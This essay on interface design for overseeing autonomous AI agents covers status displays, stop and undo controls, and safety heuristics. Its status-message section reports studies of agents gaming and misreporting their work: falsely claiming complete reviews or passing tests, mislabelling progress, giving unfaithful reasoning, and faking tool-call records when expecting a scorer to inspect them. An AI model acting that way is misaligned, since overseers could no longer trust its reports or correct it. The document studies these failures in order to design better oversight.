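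The developer starts the agent at 2:00 and goes to a meeting. The rehearsal succeeds at 2:12, and the agent moves on to the live database, which has 2 million addresses. By 2:15 it has made the backup and added the columns. It then copies 120 batches of 10,000 addresses. At 2:31 the next batch stalls because the billing program has locked some of the same records. The developer comes back at 2:43, expecting the rehearsal to still be running.

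If the screen shows only a progress spinner and the word "Working", the developer learns only that the agent has not finished. The spinner looked the same during the rehearsal and would look the same if the batch were stuck all night.

**An activity log** lists every command with its time and result, so it has the facts the developer needs about the past. A line from 2:12 gives the address of the live database, other lines show that 120 batches took about eight seconds each, and the last command has a start time but no result. But the developer has to find these facts among hundreds of lines, and the addresses of the live database and the test copy may differ by one word. Sarter and Woods saw the same problem in cockpits, where the indicators gave pilots raw data to interpret at the busiest moments of a flight. The log also lists only commands that have already started, so it doesn't warn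 the developer that the agent will soon delete a column.

**A plan view** shows the six steps, with two ticked and the third 60% complete. It gives the developer the best idea of what comes next, including the deletion. However, the rehearsal had the same six steps, so a developer who expects a rehearsal sees nothing to contradict that. Like the ambiguous number in the cockpit, the plan view fits both interpretations. The 60% figure is accurate but has not changed for 12 minutes.

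| Status element | Spinner | Activity log | Plan view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current mode | No | Yes, in one line from 2:12 | No, both runs look alike |
| Current action | No | Yes, as a command | Yes |
| Next steps | No | No | Yes |
| Authority held | No | No | No |
| Confidence | No | No | No |
| Changes so far | No | Yes, across hundreds of lines | In part, as completed steps |
| Progress | No | Only by working out the delay | In part, with no sign of the stall |

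A short status message could cover all seven: "LIVE DATABASE. Copying addresses: 1.2 million of 2 million done. No progress for 12 minutes because billing has locked some records. Backup made and new columns added. Next: check the copied addresses, switch the shop to the new columns, delete the old column. The agent will not ask before deleting. In rehearsal, 3% of addresses did not split correctly." The developer can see from this that the run is live and that the agent is about to delete a column that may be the only place some addresses survive.

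### When the agent writes its own status

A status message helps only if it is true. A language model can produce one the same way it produces any other text, and it can describe a step that never happened. Designers therefore need to separate the model's narration of its work from the records that the surrounding software stores while running the model's commands, such as each command, its time, its output and the files it changed. The software makes these records whether or not the model mentions the step.

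In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and checked each final report against the record of what the agent had opened. The test was lenient, counting a whole file as covered if the record included one line unique to it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review in its report, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

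The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed the most, 76.8%, but they at least warned the reader. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the job to other agents improved coverage but did not make the reports on incomplete reviews more honest, so a main agent's summary of its helpers' work needs checking too. The researchers made the tasks large because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so the rates probably overstate the problem for short, simple jobs.

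The rate is lower but still high in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to logging, so the rate may differ in company projects.

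Yang and colleagues also analyzed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often when the agent had made real edits and tests had passed. In one session, a user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent added code to create them and said this ensured the tables would exist. But the code discarded every instruction because each began with a comment. The user discovered this only when the same errors came back.

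In another case, a database migration task required the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but the code skipped the indexes on tables that already had a certain type of key. An activity log would have shown two genuine passes and no error.

*MCAIR* (2026) defines a false report of completion as a mismatch between the report and the record of execution. Designers can use the same definition, since software can look for a mismatch without determining whether the model meant to deceive anyone. The display also needs to distinguish "failed" from "did not run". As *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) points out, a crashed test runner does not justify a report that the tests pass.

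AI models' progress reports can be much less accurate in the middle of a task than at the start or end. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had models handle simulated telecom support cases and label each message with the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or complete. They then compared the labels with the state of the simulation. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between.

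The direction of these errors matters for a display. In the five systems that did worst in the middle of a task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels named a stage before any action. An operator who relied on them would think nothing had changed yet, which is dangerous during a live migration. Newer models may err at other stages. Once the researchers corrected for a formatting problem, GPT-6 Astra labeled every mid-task message correctly but recognized only 48.1% of completed tasks as complete. That error is safer, though a progress bar based on its labels would often seem stuck when the work was done. Some of those completed cases ended in a transfer to a human, and whether that counts as "complete" is open to interpretation.

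### Whether stated reasons help

Many models write out a chain of thought, which is text that works towards an answer, and a designer might show it to users as the agent's reasons. To test whether this text is faithful, researchers often add a hint to a question and, if the answer follows the hint, check whether the text mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems in writing, mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Lie to Me* (2026) cites another study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although that study used only one kind of hint.

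The results are better when the task is hard. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites evidence of "performative" reasoning, where the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. An agent probably does need to work through the order of steps in a migration, so a developer may be able to spot a bad plan by reading its reasoning. But the locked records or the live database may have affected what the agent did even if the text never mentions them.

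The model does not need to narrate most of the seven elements. The surrounding software can read the mode, current action and permissions from its own settings and records, compare the database before and after an action, and time how long a command has been running. Next steps usually have to come from the model. Confidence can come from either source, but a failure rate measured in rehearsal is better evidence than the model's statement that it is "fairly sure". A display should label the entries that are based only on the model's output.

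Records also have limits, because they show only what the system ran, which may be less than the task required. One agent in Yang and colleagues' sample ran a code checker and kept only the output line that listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The line was genuine, but it showed only that the checker had run. The agent then reported "All clean", and a later check found a formatting error.

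An agent may also be able to tamper with records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls, the entries that record an agent's use of other software. The agents had expected a scorer to inspect those transcripts. The log should therefore be stored where the agent cannot write to it, and the display should query the database directly for important facts.

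### The case against showing more

Every extra item on a display takes some of the operator's attention, and Endsley identifies attention and working memory as main limits on situation awareness. Sarter and Woods warned of data overload, in which people view a large process through a small screen and miss the important reading. Chen and colleagues accept that more information should increase the operator's workload, but later experiments have had mixed results. In their review, Zhu and colleagues found that too much explanation makes people less efficient, while too little reduces trust. They also cite a study in which implicit communication improved results but left users understanding less, so a display can help people finish a task without helping them supervise it.

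Alarms let the operator look away, but they work badly when real problems are rare. Yang and colleagues built a checker that uses a language model to compare an agent's report with its records. It caught 87% of false claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of sound ones. About one claim in five was false in their test, so 91% of the alarms were correct. If agents improved until only one claim in 1,000 was false, the same checker would catch about nine of the ten false claims in a set of 10,000 and wrongly flag about 220 sound ones, or roughly 25 false alarms for every real one. The alarms would therefore become less reliable as agents improved, and an operator who had dismissed 25 false alarms in a row would probably dismiss a real one too.

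Status reports can also give false reassurance. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" in the live system. The health check was real, but it had tested the previous version, and the new one had not started. Such details make a report more convincing without making it more accurate. A row of green ticks can also encourage over-reliance, because it looks as if someone has already done the checking.

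These objections are strong against putting everything on one screen but weaker against showing a few well-chosen things, which the main design responses aim to do.

**Layered detail** puts a short status message first, with the plan and the log behind it. One robot display in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) has an "at a glance" panel with icons for the robot's plan, its main motivation and the outcome it predicts. Many people never open the lower layers, so anything that would immediately change an operator's decision, such as "live database" or "about to delete", belongs at the top.

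**Alerts on exceptions** interrupt the operator only when something unexpected happens. In the migration, this might be the switch to the live database, a batch that takes far longer than usual, or an approaching step that can't be undone. Sarter and Woods suggested signaling mode changes through sound or touch, since pilots' eyes are often busy. A phone notification could do the same for someone in a meeting. The surrounding software, not the agent, should trigger the alerts, using its own records.

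Setting the threshold is difficult. A one-minute limit would have caught the stalled batch at 2:32, but it would also have raised a false alarm during the three minutes of preparation. Limits based on how long each kind of step normally takes would avoid such false alarms. Silence can mean either that all is well or that the monitoring software has crashed, and showing the time of the last update lets the operator tell which.

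**Summaries of changes** answer the pilots' fourth question, how the system reached its current state. Sarter and Woods proposed "history" displays that show what the automation has done and will probably do next. For coding agents, Yang and colleagues recommend that each claim of success include the version it applies to, the test conditions, the supporting record and what remains unchecked. They have not yet tested whether such reports improve people's decisions.

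In the migration, an agent might report "All addresses migrated successfully," which would give a developer no reason to stop it from deleting the old column. A summary in the recommended form, drawn from the database after the copying step, could be "In the live database, 1,940,000 of 2,000,000 addresses were copied. The other 60,000 did not split correctly and exist only in the old column. Nobody has tested the checkout page with the new columns."

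## Stopping, correcting and undoing an autonomous system

When a status message shows that an agent is about to delete a database column, the developer still needs a way to prevent it. Nielsen's "user control and freedom" heuristic calls for exit and undo, but these are not enough because an agent keeps working while the user looks for them. For a system that acts by itself, the heuristic has to cover seven kinds of control.

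| Control | What it does | Example from the address migration |
|---|---|---|
| Approving beforehand | Holds an action until a person agrees | The agent needs a "yes" before it deletes the old column |
| Pausing | Halts the work and keeps its progress | Copying waits until the billing program has finished |
| Stopping | Ends the run | The developer cancels the migration at 60% |
| Overriding | Replaces the system's decision with a person's | The developer keeps the column that the agent chose to delete |
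| Correcting | Changes the instruction or fixes a result | Apartment numbers go into a field of their own |
| Undoing | Reverses what has already happened | The developer restores the backup |
| Setting standing limits | Rules out some actions for the whole run | The agent's account has no permission to delete columns |

### How each control works and fails

On the scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, a computer at level 5 acts only if a person approves, while a computer at level 6 acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reprints the scale in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) to criticize it. If a developer is in a meeting when an agent proposes deleting a column of data, a level 5 agent waits, while a level 6 agent deletes the column once the time for a veto runs out. Level 5 is safer only if people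 read the requests, and finding out how often they do requires records of real use.

Pausing is less drastic than stopping because the agent can resume. However, an agent that pauses in the middle of a batch may keep records locked that other programs need, and the situation can change before it resumes. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TaskVM, a prototype that handles such changes for agents that operate ordinary apps. If a colleague edits a shared document during the pause, TaskVM marks the conflict and prompts the user to settle it instead of overwriting the colleague's change.

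Stopping an agent can leave its work unfinished. If it was moving a shop's addresses from one column into several, half may be in the new columns and half in the old one, which can be worse than finishing or never starting. Users may also hesitate to stop an agent because of what they would lose. According to *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), most agents now make people either wait for a result that may be wrong or interrupt and lose all progress.

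An override is useful only to someone who knows it exists and when to use it. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic flight-control system, MCAS, that depended on a single sensor. According to Shneiderman, its designers believed it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to switch to manual control. An informed person can also override a system that was right, and the evidence on how often this happens is central to the dispute over human control described below.

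It can be unclear how much a correction covers. When Microsoft's team tested its draft guidelines, several evaluators confused correcting one result with changing a setting for all future results. Amershi and colleagues added the word "global" to guideline 17 to separate the two. This confusion is more serious with an agent. A user who says "don't email Sam about this" may believe Sam will get no more emails, while the agent applies the correction to only one message.

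Limits set in advance work even when nobody is watching the system. Shneiderman gives the example of a pump that lets hospital patients control their own pain relief. The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and the pump then blocks further doses, typically for 6 to 10 minutes, and caps the total over one to four hours. On jet aircraft, reverse thrust engages only after a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

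A limit fails when its designer has not foreseen the harm. For example, a ban on deleting columns would not stop an agent from overwriting every address with a blank. Limits that are too strict also cause problems, and Shneiderman mentions cars that lock their doors too often. Some limits only detect violations. In TaskVM, users mark facts that must not change, such as a flight booking when a meeting moves, and a separate program compares the protected values with new screenshots. The agent may already have changed the booking by then, and the program can check only what appears on a screen.

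### Why typing "stop" is different

Unlike an external stop, a typed "stop" has to pass through the agent itself, and it waits until the agent's software checks for new input. Zhai and colleagues designed their system so that users could interrupt it, but even that system checks for messages only after each event, so a message sent during a long command waits until the command finishes.

The language model then has to interpret "stop", which could mean "stop deleting newsletters", "stop asking me questions" or "stop everything". Finally, it has to produce something other than its next planned action. If the model has misunderstood the task, that misunderstanding also affects how it interprets the order to halt. LookOut's "go away" also relied on software to recognize the phrase, but the worst outcome there was an animated character that stayed on the screen.

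An external stop acts on the software and permissions around the model, for example by ending the agent's process, cutting its network connection, or revoking the passwords and access keys it uses. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) assigns interruption to the runtime, the software that carries out the agent's commands. It lists six interruptions: pause, modify, narrow, escalate to a person, defer and roll back. One can lead to another, as when a paused action goes ahead in modified form or a deferred action times out and triggers a rollback. The list does not include a permanent stop, although a pause that nobody lifts has much the same effect.

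A "Stop" button may end the agent's process or only send the model a message, and users cannot tell which from the label. A design team can find out by testing whether the button still works when the model ignores all input.

External stops also have limits. Ending the agent's process on a laptop does not recall a command that a remote database has already received, and it may not stop other agents that the first one started. Canceling the access keys blocks later actions wherever they come from, but it does not recall an email that has already been sent. The operator also has to be able to reach the control. A control that exists only on an office computer is of little use to someone who sees the warning on a phone.

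### How much damage happens before a halt

No stop works instantly, because a person has to notice the problem and reach the control before it can take effect. If the system does harm at a steady rate throughout, then

damage = rate × (time to notice + time to reach the control + time to take effect)

Suppose an agent meant to archive newsletters starts deleting personal emails at 5 a second. Its owner notices after 8 seconds and takes 4 more to reach the stop control, which stops the agent 2 seconds later. By then, the agent has deleted 5 × (8 + 4 + 2) = 70 emails.

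Noticing the problem accounts for 40 of the 70 emails lost, reaching the control for 20, and the control's own delay for 10. A button that worked instantly would therefore save only 10 emails, while an alert that halved the time to notice would save 20. A typed "stop" takes longer to act. If it had to wait 20 seconds for the current command to finish, the loss would be 5 × (8 + 4 + 20) = 160 emails.

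At 50 deletions a second, the agent would delete 700 emails in the same 14 seconds. To keep the loss to 70, the owner would have to notice, reach the control and halt the agent within 1.4 seconds, which is barely enough time to read a short warning. At 500 a second, the limit is 0.14 seconds, too short for anyone to react. This calculation also applies only when harm comes one item at a time. A single command can delete a column of 2 million addresses, and stopping the agent afterwards saves none of them.

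*Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that trading programs could destabilize a market before traders can react, which would make the traders' authority over the programs meaningless. Shneiderman notes that crashes caused by high-frequency trading have lost billions of dollars in a few minutes, but that market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate logs. He accepts that airbags and anti-lock brakes leave no time for human control. Such systems depend on extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use.

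Faster systems therefore need more of their protection in place before they act. If the runtime pauses the email agent after every 20 deletions, the owner can lose at most 20 emails before a check, however fast the agent works and whether or not anyone is watching. But when the agent is working properly, deleting 2,000 unwanted emails would take 100 approvals, and the owner would probably stop reading them. Slowing the agent to one deletion a second would cut the loss in the example to 14 emails without any prompts, but the 2,000 deletions would take more than half an hour. A third option is to let the agent work at full speed but move the emails to a trash folder for 30 days. The agent would make just as many mistakes, but the owner could recover the emails if they looked in the folder in time.

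### What an agent can undo

In a word processor, undo restores an earlier version of the document, which is all that has changed. An agent changes both its own context (the instructions, results and notes it is working from) and the outside world, and Zhai and colleagues treat these separately. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point. Whether a change to the outside world can be undone depends on the action, and Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes.

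| Class | What undoing involves | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing, because the action changed nothing outside | Reading a file, searching a database |
| Reversible | An exact opposite action | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | An action that makes up for the first without erasing it | Canceling a ticket for a fee, sending a correction after an email |
| Irreversible | No remedy, or only one at a prohibitive cost | A settled payment, unique data deleted without a backup |

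The boundary between the last two classes depends on circumstances. Nobody can reverse a sent message once the recipient has read it. A correction is enough if the message gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it contained everyone's salary. A designer who treats every sent email as compensable will misclassify the most serious cases.

Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio, the share of the available tools that are idempotent or reversible. It shows how easily an agent could adapt if the user changed the instructions halfway through. The ratio is simple to calculate, but it counts every tool equally, regardless of how often the agent uses it. An agent with 19 tools for reading files and one for making payments scores 0.95, even if most of its actions are payments.

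**Checkpoints** are saved states to which the system can return. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its working environment together, so that the agent's record of its edits matches the edits actually in place. It also keeps information from the failed attempt, which gives the agent a chance to avoid the same mistake. This works only where software can take a snapshot of the whole environment, which is possible for a test computer but not for a customer's inbox.

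Restoring a checkpoint can cause new harm. For example, if an agent pays an invoice and then crashes, the runtime might restore it to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent's context no longer shows that the invoice was paid, so the agent pays it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several recent works on this problem, most of them preprints, and describes the remedy as a record of which actions have already had effects outside the system. After a restore, the runtime checks this record before it lets the agent repeat an action. The record helps only if someone has correctly identified which effects are irreversible.

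**Staged changes** keep an action from taking effect until a check is complete. The agent writes emails as drafts or edits a copy of a document, and a person or a program then releases the result. In the migration, the agent could switch the shop to the new columns but keep the old one for a month. Staging often delays the work less than other protections, because only the release has to wait. But a staged change can go out of date. A draft that accepts a meeting at three is wrong if someone has since moved the meeting. A reviewer who has to release 300 drafts at once may also read only the first few.

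**Compensating actions** come from database research. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described the saga, a long transaction made of separate steps, each with a compensating action to make up for it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then cannot find a rental car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply the idea to language models. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the work, and STRATUS has an "undo agent" that keeps a list of executed actions and reverses them when needed.

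Compensation fails if no action can offset the original one or if the offsetting action itself goes wrong, as when the hotel's cancellation page is down. Another problem, according to *POLAR*, is that people can examine a rollback in such systems only after it has run. TaskVM partly addresses this by showing users which completed steps a rollback would affect before it runs and marking the effects it cannot automatically offset.

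A study with 37 participants compared TaskVM with a chat interface. Both interfaces replayed recorded runs, so the outcomes were the same. With TaskVM, participants reported significantly more control over recovery and more trust. Because the outcomes were fixed, the study isolates the interface's effect on people's perceptions but cannot show whether the preview helps them recover more work.

When a user corrects an agent mid-task, the agent also has to decide how far back to go. Zhai and colleagues propose returning to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction. If a traveler changes the destination after an agent has checked the calendar, booked a hotel and emailed a colleague, the agent keeps the calendar check, cancels the hotel and sends the colleague a correction. In 1,008 runs with a real language model, this method produced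 results about as good as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. However, the tools were simulated, so the runs did not test problems such as a hotel refusing to refund a deposit. The method also uses a language model to judge which earlier actions conflict, and a wrong judgment could leave the old hotel booking in place.

Some developers see undo as a replacement for approval. *GoEX* (2024) proposed that users check an agent's actions afterwards and roll back the bad ones, with limits on how far damage can spread. This removes many interruptions, but most agents have no undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and keep long-term memories, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and that reversing outside effects such as payments was rarer still. One reason is that an agent has to prepare for rollback before anything goes wrong. If an agent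 stores a false bank account number in its memory and uses it for a month, repairing the damage requires a list of every payment that relied on that number, which the agent can produce only if it recorded those links at the time.

### When to act without asking

An agent that can undo its mistakes can reasonably act on weaker evidence of what the user wants. Horvitz's 1999 paper provides a way to calculate how much weaker. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, B the gain from acting when the user wants it, and C the cost of acting when the user does not. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It is better on average when pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

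act if p > C / (C + B)

Horvitz defines the threshold for acting as the probability at which acting and not acting have equal expected value. If a wrong action does 9 units of harm and a right one brings 1 unit of benefit, the system should act only when the action is more than 90% likely to be right. If an undo button reduces the harm to 1 unit, the threshold falls to 50%.

The threshold also changes with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more disruptive when the user is concentrating, so the system should be surer that the user wants it before opening it. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, which raises B and lowers the threshold.

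Horvitz then lets the system ask the user, which creates two thresholds. The system does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts without asking above the higher one. Suppose the attention lost to a question counts as a loss of 0.1 and the user always answers correctly. With C = 9 and B = 1, asking is better than doing nothing once p exceeds 0.1, and acting without asking is better than asking only when p exceeds about 0.99. The 90% threshold therefore applies when the system cannot ask. If a question takes little attention, the system should be almost certain before it acts without asking. With undo, the higher threshold drops to 0.9. LookOut let users set both thresholds.

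The rule is sound for a single, well-understood action, but it leaves out several things that matter for agents:

- **Reliable probabilities.** LookOut's designers trained it on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, to estimate one thing: whether the user wanted the calendar. An agent that handles any request has no comparable set of examples for most of its actions, and its stated confidence may be wrong.
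- **Long tasks.** If each of 30 actions has an independent 95% chance of being wanted, the chance that the user wants all 30 is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Every step can pass the test while the task as a whole fails it.
- **Undo that comes too late.** The fall from 9 to 1 assumes that users notice every mistake in time. If they notice half, the average cost is 5 and the threshold is 83%.
- **Other people.** C covers the cost to the user. A customer who receives a wrong invoice also bears a cost, but does not set the thresholds.
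- **Permission.** A user may want an action that the employer forbids. No value of p makes it acceptable, which is why an agent needs standing limits as well as a threshold.

### How much control people should keep

In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Shneiderman and the software agent researcher Pattie Maes debated whether people should hand over tasks to software at all. Horvitz later tried to combine the approaches they represented. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people act on visible objects, see the result at once and can reverse it. He argued that such interfaces are predictable, and that people who can predict what their actions will do are willing to take responsibility for them. He thought talk of intelligent agents made it seem as if the computer was responsible.

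Maes replied that people would have to delegate because computers were becoming more complex, users less expert and tasks more numerous. She compared an agent to a car mechanic. She did not know exactly how the mechanic would fix her car and did not mind giving up control over the details if the job was done well enough. She thought users should still be able to bypass the agent. One of her group's agents sold secondhand CDs within limits the owner set, such as an asking price of $12, a minimum of $9 and a deadline of two months.

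Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests, partly because they were discussing different work. Maes said she had chosen applications in which mistakes did little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. When someone asked about cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman answered that people cannot solve problems in an emergency and can do only what they have rehearsed. If they are unsure what an automatic system will do, they are likely to switch it off, even when it could have helped. Today's agents can make payments and delete databases, so their tasks have moved closer to the high-risk work Shneiderman was discussing.

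Maes also required that users "must never feel out of control". But users can feel in control without having control. Participants in the TaskVM study felt more in control of recordings whose outcomes they could not change, and a user may feel safe with a stop button that only sends a message.

By 2020, Shneiderman had stopped presenting automation and human control as opposites and instead drew them as separate axes. He criticized the Sheridan and Verplank scale for implying that more automation always reduces control. For most complex tasks, he aims for high levels of both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the user sees the picture before taking it and can tap on a different focus point. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) adds that the axes distinguish two kinds of failure: too much automation with too little control, as on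 the 737 MAX, and too much control with too little automation, which lets people make mistakes that a simple interlock would prevent.

The camera is a good example partly because Shneiderman had described problems with one in 1997. Someone at the debate took pictures with his autofocus camera without knowing that it focused on a small area in the center, and almost all of them came out blurred. The phone camera automates more and still gives the user more control, mainly because it shows the result in advance and a bad picture does no harm. An agent that sends 50 emails can offer a similar preview, but someone has to read all 50. An agent that reacts to events as they happen cannot offer one. Shneiderman's claim is therefore convincing where people can see and judge the result quickly. It is hard to test in general because, as he acknowledges, researchers still need objective measures of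 control and autonomy.

A stronger objection is that people cannot oversee a system they cannot follow. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that called for people to supervise algorithms in areas such as policing, courts and welfare. He compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Explanations did not help people use predictions better and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more. Training did not remove people's tendency to defer to a machine.

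Green argues that ineffective oversight does harm because it makes a faulty system look safe and shifts blame from the officials who chose the system to the employees who have to use it. This challenges Shneiderman's argument about responsibility, because a person can be formally responsible without any real power to prevent the harm.

Green's evidence applies better to approval prompts than to stop controls. It concerns people who judge one recommendation at a time, often without learning whether it was right. Approving an agent's plan is a similar task, so his conclusions are a serious warning about approval prompts. Halting an agent that is visibly deleting the wrong emails requires much less judgment. Green also cites an exception in his own field, an evaluation in which staff at a child welfare agency caught many of an algorithm's errors. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence against simply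 handing over more decisions. In one study, giving agents more autonomy in morally significant decisions reduced people's trust and sense of control.

Green does not want to leave decisions to algorithms either. He proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the justification before the system goes into use. Shneiderman also calls for independent oversight, so they differ mostly on how much to expect from the human operator. For an agent's stop control, the equivalent evidence would be the measured time from the first wrong action to the halt, with an operator who is busy with something else when that action happens.

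## Which heuristics hold for safety-relevant controls

Some industries already have rules for controls whose misuse can injure people. Operators of infusion pumps, automated cars, nuclear plants and airliners must understand what the machine is doing and sometimes take over from it. Comparing Nielsen's ten heuristics with the rules for these machines helps show which heuristics still apply when a mistake can injure someone.

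### Four sets of rules

The medical list is the closest to Nielsen's. In 2003, Zhang and colleagues combined his heuristics with Shneiderman's rules into a set of 14 and used it to inspect infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient at a set rate. *Development and Use of Heuristics to Evaluate Neonatal Medical Devices* (Johnston, Asma and colleagues, 2021) reprints the 14 with definitions. Several cover only part of one of Nielsen's rules. For example, "users in control" and "reversible actions" both fall under his "user control and freedom". The less familiar "clear closure" means telling users when a task has finished.

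Johnston and colleagues added five rules for newborn care in hospitals with few resources. One, "access to baby", requires that staff can take the baby out of the device quickly at any time. This works like an external stop because it protects the baby whatever the device's software is doing.

*Checklist for Expert Evaluation of HMIs of Automated Vehicles* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2020) lists 20 items for inspecting the displays and controls of a car that drives itself under some conditions but may ask the driver to take over. Two experts take turns driving through a fixed set of situations. Each rates every item as a major concern, a minor concern or no concern, or marks it as needing measurement, and the two then agree on a joint rating. The developers have tried out the checklist in three validation studies. It is part of a wider test procedure, and Naujoks, Hergeth and colleagues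 (2019) emphasize in *Test procedure for evaluating the human–machine interface* that this procedure covers minimum requirements and leaves out controllability, misuse and acceptance.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has by far the longest set, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, last revised in 2020. The guidelines, which NRC staff use to review control rooms, cover details as small as the flash rate of warning lights and include a chapter on automation.

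US regulators added the flight deck rule in 2013 after a working group noted that "design characteristics can contribute to flightcrew error" (Federal Register, 2013). *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires equipment to behave predictably and allow a trained crew to intervene. "To the extent practicable", the equipment must also help the crew manage errors that designers can reasonably expect. The rule excludes malicious and reckless acts and poor manual flying, so it mostly covers ordinary mistakes by competent people.

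### Status, modes, alarms and takeover

| Subject | Medical devices | Automated cars | Nuclear plants | Flight decks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Say what is going on and when a task is complete | Show whether the automation is working, engaged, unavailable, faulty or asking the driver to take over | Show goals, progress, inputs and current reliability | Make the crew aware of the effects of their actions where safety depends on it |
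| Modes | No separate rule | Display the mode continuously and signal every change | Keep modes few, and announce an automatic change before it happens and again when it does | Behavior must be predictable and unambiguous |
| Alarms | Error messages must help users understand and recover | Urgent messages reach more than one sense and direct the driver towards the danger | Urgent alarms have a fixed, always visible place, and users cannot disable their sound | No specific rule |
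| Manual takeover | Users are in control and can reverse actions | Prevent accidental switching on or off | Users can redirect, stop or take over, with some exceptions | The crew can intervene in a way that suits the task |

The NRC's nuclear guidelines on status call for displays that show the automation together with the equipment it controls, because a correct reading can hide a fault. If an automatic pump keeps a leaking tank at its set level, operators who watch only the level may not notice the leak until the pump can no longer add enough water. An agent that retries every failed payment until it goes through could hide a failing payment service in the same way.

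The NRC also asks for a clear difference between simulation and real operation, such as a blinking "Simulation" symbol. In the address migration described earlier, a symbol like this would have given a clue by disappearing when the agent moved to the live database. Labeling the live run would be safer, because people are bad at noticing that something is missing.

During a serious fault, a control room can receive many alarms at once. NRC suggests delaying the sound and flashing of alarms that need no immediate response and do not indicate a threat to plant safety, then presenting them automatically once operators have dealt with the urgent ones. When alarms come in quickly, displays with a fixed place for each alarm generally work better than lists of messages, and NRC advises against lists that scroll. Many agents report problems in a chat window, where new messages push older ones off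 the screen, much as in a scrolling list.

The exceptions to manual takeover are automation that is mandatory and automation that does what people cannot. For example, an emergency reactor shutdown is automatic because operators cannot carry it out reliably in the time available, so they mainly act as backup. The vehicle checklist has no item on how easily a driver can override the car. Experts at a 2019 workshop considered adding one, but Schömig and colleagues left it out because nobody yet knew whether easy overriding was good or bad. A driver may need to take over within seconds, but if a light touch on the steering is enough, the driver could also take over by accident.

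### A verdict on each heuristic

The verdicts below are based on comparing each heuristic's wording with the four sets of rules. They are judgments, and another reader could reasonably rate some heuristics one step higher or lower. "Conflicts with safety" means that applying the heuristic to every command would break a safety rule, so designers need to make exceptions to it but don't need to drop it.

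| Heuristic | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of system status | Holds with changes | Feedback after an action is not enough. Cars must display the mode continuously, and nuclear systems should announce automatic mode changes in advance |
| Match between system and the real world | Holds as written | The medical list and the vehicle checklist both ask for language that users understand |
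| User control and freedom | Conflicts with safety | Nuclear systems refuse some unsafe commands, and some automatic actions are mandatory |
| Consistency and standards | Holds with changes | Displays should be consistent, but dangerous commands in a nuclear plant need a form of their own |
| Error prevention | Holds as written | The medical list repeats it, and the nuclear guidelines do not accept limiting the damage as a substitute |
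| Recognition rather than recall | Holds as written | Nuclear operators should choose equipment from a menu or diagram instead of remembering its code |
| Flexibility and efficiency of use | Conflicts with safety | The nuclear guidelines require deliberate effort for actions with serious consequences |
| Aesthetic and minimalist design | Holds with changes | Mode indicators and urgent alarms stay on the screen even if users rarely need them |
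| Help users recognize, diagnose and recover from errors | Holds with changes | An urgent warning has to give the required action first and leave most of the explanation for later |
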